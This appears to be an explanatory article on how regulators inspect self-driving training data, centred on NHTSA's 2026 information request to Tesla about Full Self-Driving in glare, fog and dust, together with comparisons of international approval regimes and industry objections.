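An inspector can demand a lot of information after the fact. On 2 July 2026, NHTSA sent a letter with 24 requests as part of EA26002, its investigation into how Full Self-Driving performs in glare, fog and dust. It set a deadline of 12 August, which it later extended for some of the requests. The penalty for refusing to answer is up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations.

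Training data is among the records. Request 15 covers two updates to the software that detects poor visibility, called Legacy Vision Failsafe and Vision Failsafe Ranker. For each one, NHTSA wants:

- the sizes of the training, validation and test sets
- the number of examples of fog, glare and airborne dust in them
- the dates on which Tesla expanded or changed the data
- counts of correct and false alarms and of missed and correctly ignored cases
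- ten randomly selected training examples of each condition that triggers the failsafe

In Request 16, NHTSA asks Tesla about updates released since April 2023 that were meant to reduce false detections and unnecessary braking in poor visibility. Tesla must describe its method for each update (NHTSA's examples include adding data and improving labels) and report any trade-off, such as more missed hazards.

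Ten examples are enough to show an engineer what the data looks like, but too few to measure its quality. Under the sampling rule used earlier for lane labels, finding no errors in ten examples supports only the claim that fewer than 26% of the labels for that condition are wrong. If 1% were wrong, a sample of ten would have a 90% chance of containing no errors.

Another problem is that NHTSA defines the sample by tags such as "fog", so the sample will not include foggy images that annotators wrongly tagged as clear. Those images are the most likely to train the software to miss fog, which is close to the defect that NHTSA alleges.

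In its letter, NHTSA does not specifically request lane labels, labelling instructions or a record of who changed each label. The letter can help NHTSA find out whether Tesla used enough foggy images, but it is poorly suited to finding sabotage, which NHTSA has not alleged.

In other respects, the letter goes deeper than a typical approval review. NHTSA demands emails, meeting notes and test records related to an internal Tesla document called "Radar Saves Us", which the agency considers relevant to what Tesla understood about the limits of using cameras alone. NHTSA also asks which visibility conditions the system cannot recognise. But the letter came more than two and a half years after the first fatal crash in the investigation.

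### Dataset, summary or behaviour

The table compares what an inspector would normally see under each regime as of December 2026.

| Regime | Main dates | What an inspector normally sees | Access to the dataset |
|---|---|---|---|
| UN Regulation 155 | Adopted June 2020, in force January 2021 | A summary of security processes and risks | Possible, but not routine |
| UN Regulation 157 | Adopted June 2020, in force January 2021 | Driving behaviour and a summary of the safety concept | Confidential analyses open to inspection |
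| UN Regulation 171 | Adopted March 2024, in force September 2024 | Mainly behaviour, with supporting documents | No specific duty |
| New UN regulation on automated driving | Forum vote June 2026, in force January 2027 at the earliest | A safety case, an audit and some behaviour | Depends on the safety case and the authority |
| EU rules for fully automated vehicles | Adopted August 2022, in force September 2022 | A summary and behaviour | No entry for it on the application form |
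| EU AI Act | In force August 2024 | Nothing directly for cars | Only through future vehicle rules |
| UK Automated Vehicles Act | Law since May 2024, full operation planned for late 2027 | Evidence for authorisation, with details in later rules | Through powers to demand information |
| China | Three standards in force January 2026, Level 2 standard proposed for January 2027 | Behaviour and company documents | No general duty to submit it |
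| United States | Self-certification since 1966, crash reports since 2021 | Nothing before sale, then crash reports | On demand in an investigation |

No inspector routinely receives the whole training set under any of these regimes. Approval authorities get a summary early, while American investigators can get images and internal emails, but usually only after crashes.

### The developers' objections

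The Alliance for Automotive Innovation supported adoption of the global technical regulation but opposed a review before sale in the United States. One of its main concerns is trade secrets, because a detailed safety case reveals design decisions, test methods and suppliers. An assessor might also use what it learned from one company's documents to judge a competitor.

Confidentiality rules can deal with much of this. Under UN Regulation 157, the most sensitive material can stay on the carmaker's premises, and NHTSA lets companies submit a redacted version for the public. Similarly, an inspector could check labels by choosing images at random and having outside annotators relabel them at the company's offices, so that only the number of errors leaves the building. Checking the 5% limit for all 16 groups of motorway exits described earlier takes 944 labels, or about 31 hours of work at two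 minutes each.

The Alliance also argues that no country has the technical capacity to assess safety cases in the depth the global text calls for, and that the text sets no deadline for a decision and no route of appeal. BMW's Level 3 system is partial evidence against the capacity claim, because regulators approved it on the basis of a detailed safety framework. But that system drives only in motorway traffic jams at up to 60 km/h, so its approval does not show that an authority could assess a driverless taxi in a city. Without deadlines, a shortage of qualified assessors could delay good systems as well as bad ones.

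Inspectors with access to the data could overlook poisoned images as easily as the company's own reviewers could. They would probably learn more by testing whether those reviewers catch known poisoned images than by browsing the dataset themselves.

Another objection is that the targets are vague. The draft global text requires a car to drive at least as well as a "competent and careful human driver" and not to cause collisions. The Alliance points out that nobody has defined the first standard in measurable terms and that no machine can always meet the second. The guidance document may help, but authorities could still reach different decisions on the same evidence. The motoring federation FIA welcomed the rules in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted*, but it too regards them as a beginning rather than definitive validation of the technology.

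These criticisms apply less to data than to driving. A limit such as "fewer than 5% of the labels in each group follow the wrong line" can be measured, and two assessors with the same images should usually agree on whether it is met. A regulator could require companies to set and test such limits without deciding how good a human driver is.

In the United States, unlike in most other countries, lawyers suing a carmaker can obtain its internal documents, so a frank list of known weaknesses could become evidence against the company. The Alliance wants legal protection for internal safety analyses. Without it, engineers may write less down, which would make the safety case less useful. But too much protection could prevent injured people from proving that a company knew about a fault.

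Carmakers also say they cannot always see what their suppliers' own suppliers do. This strengthens the case for inspecting labels, because a carmaker that does not know which firm labelled its images cannot check that firm's instructions or trace an error back to the people who made it.

The Alliance proposes instead that NHTSA review documents and carry out audits without holding up sales, and that a separate team inside the company be allowed to act as the independent reviewer. This would avoid most of the delay, but the first customers would be driving the cars before anyone outside the company had seen the evidence. The internal team would also work for the company that wants to sell the cars. Even so, a random label check in the first month of sales would reach the data far sooner than NHTSA's letter to Tesla did.
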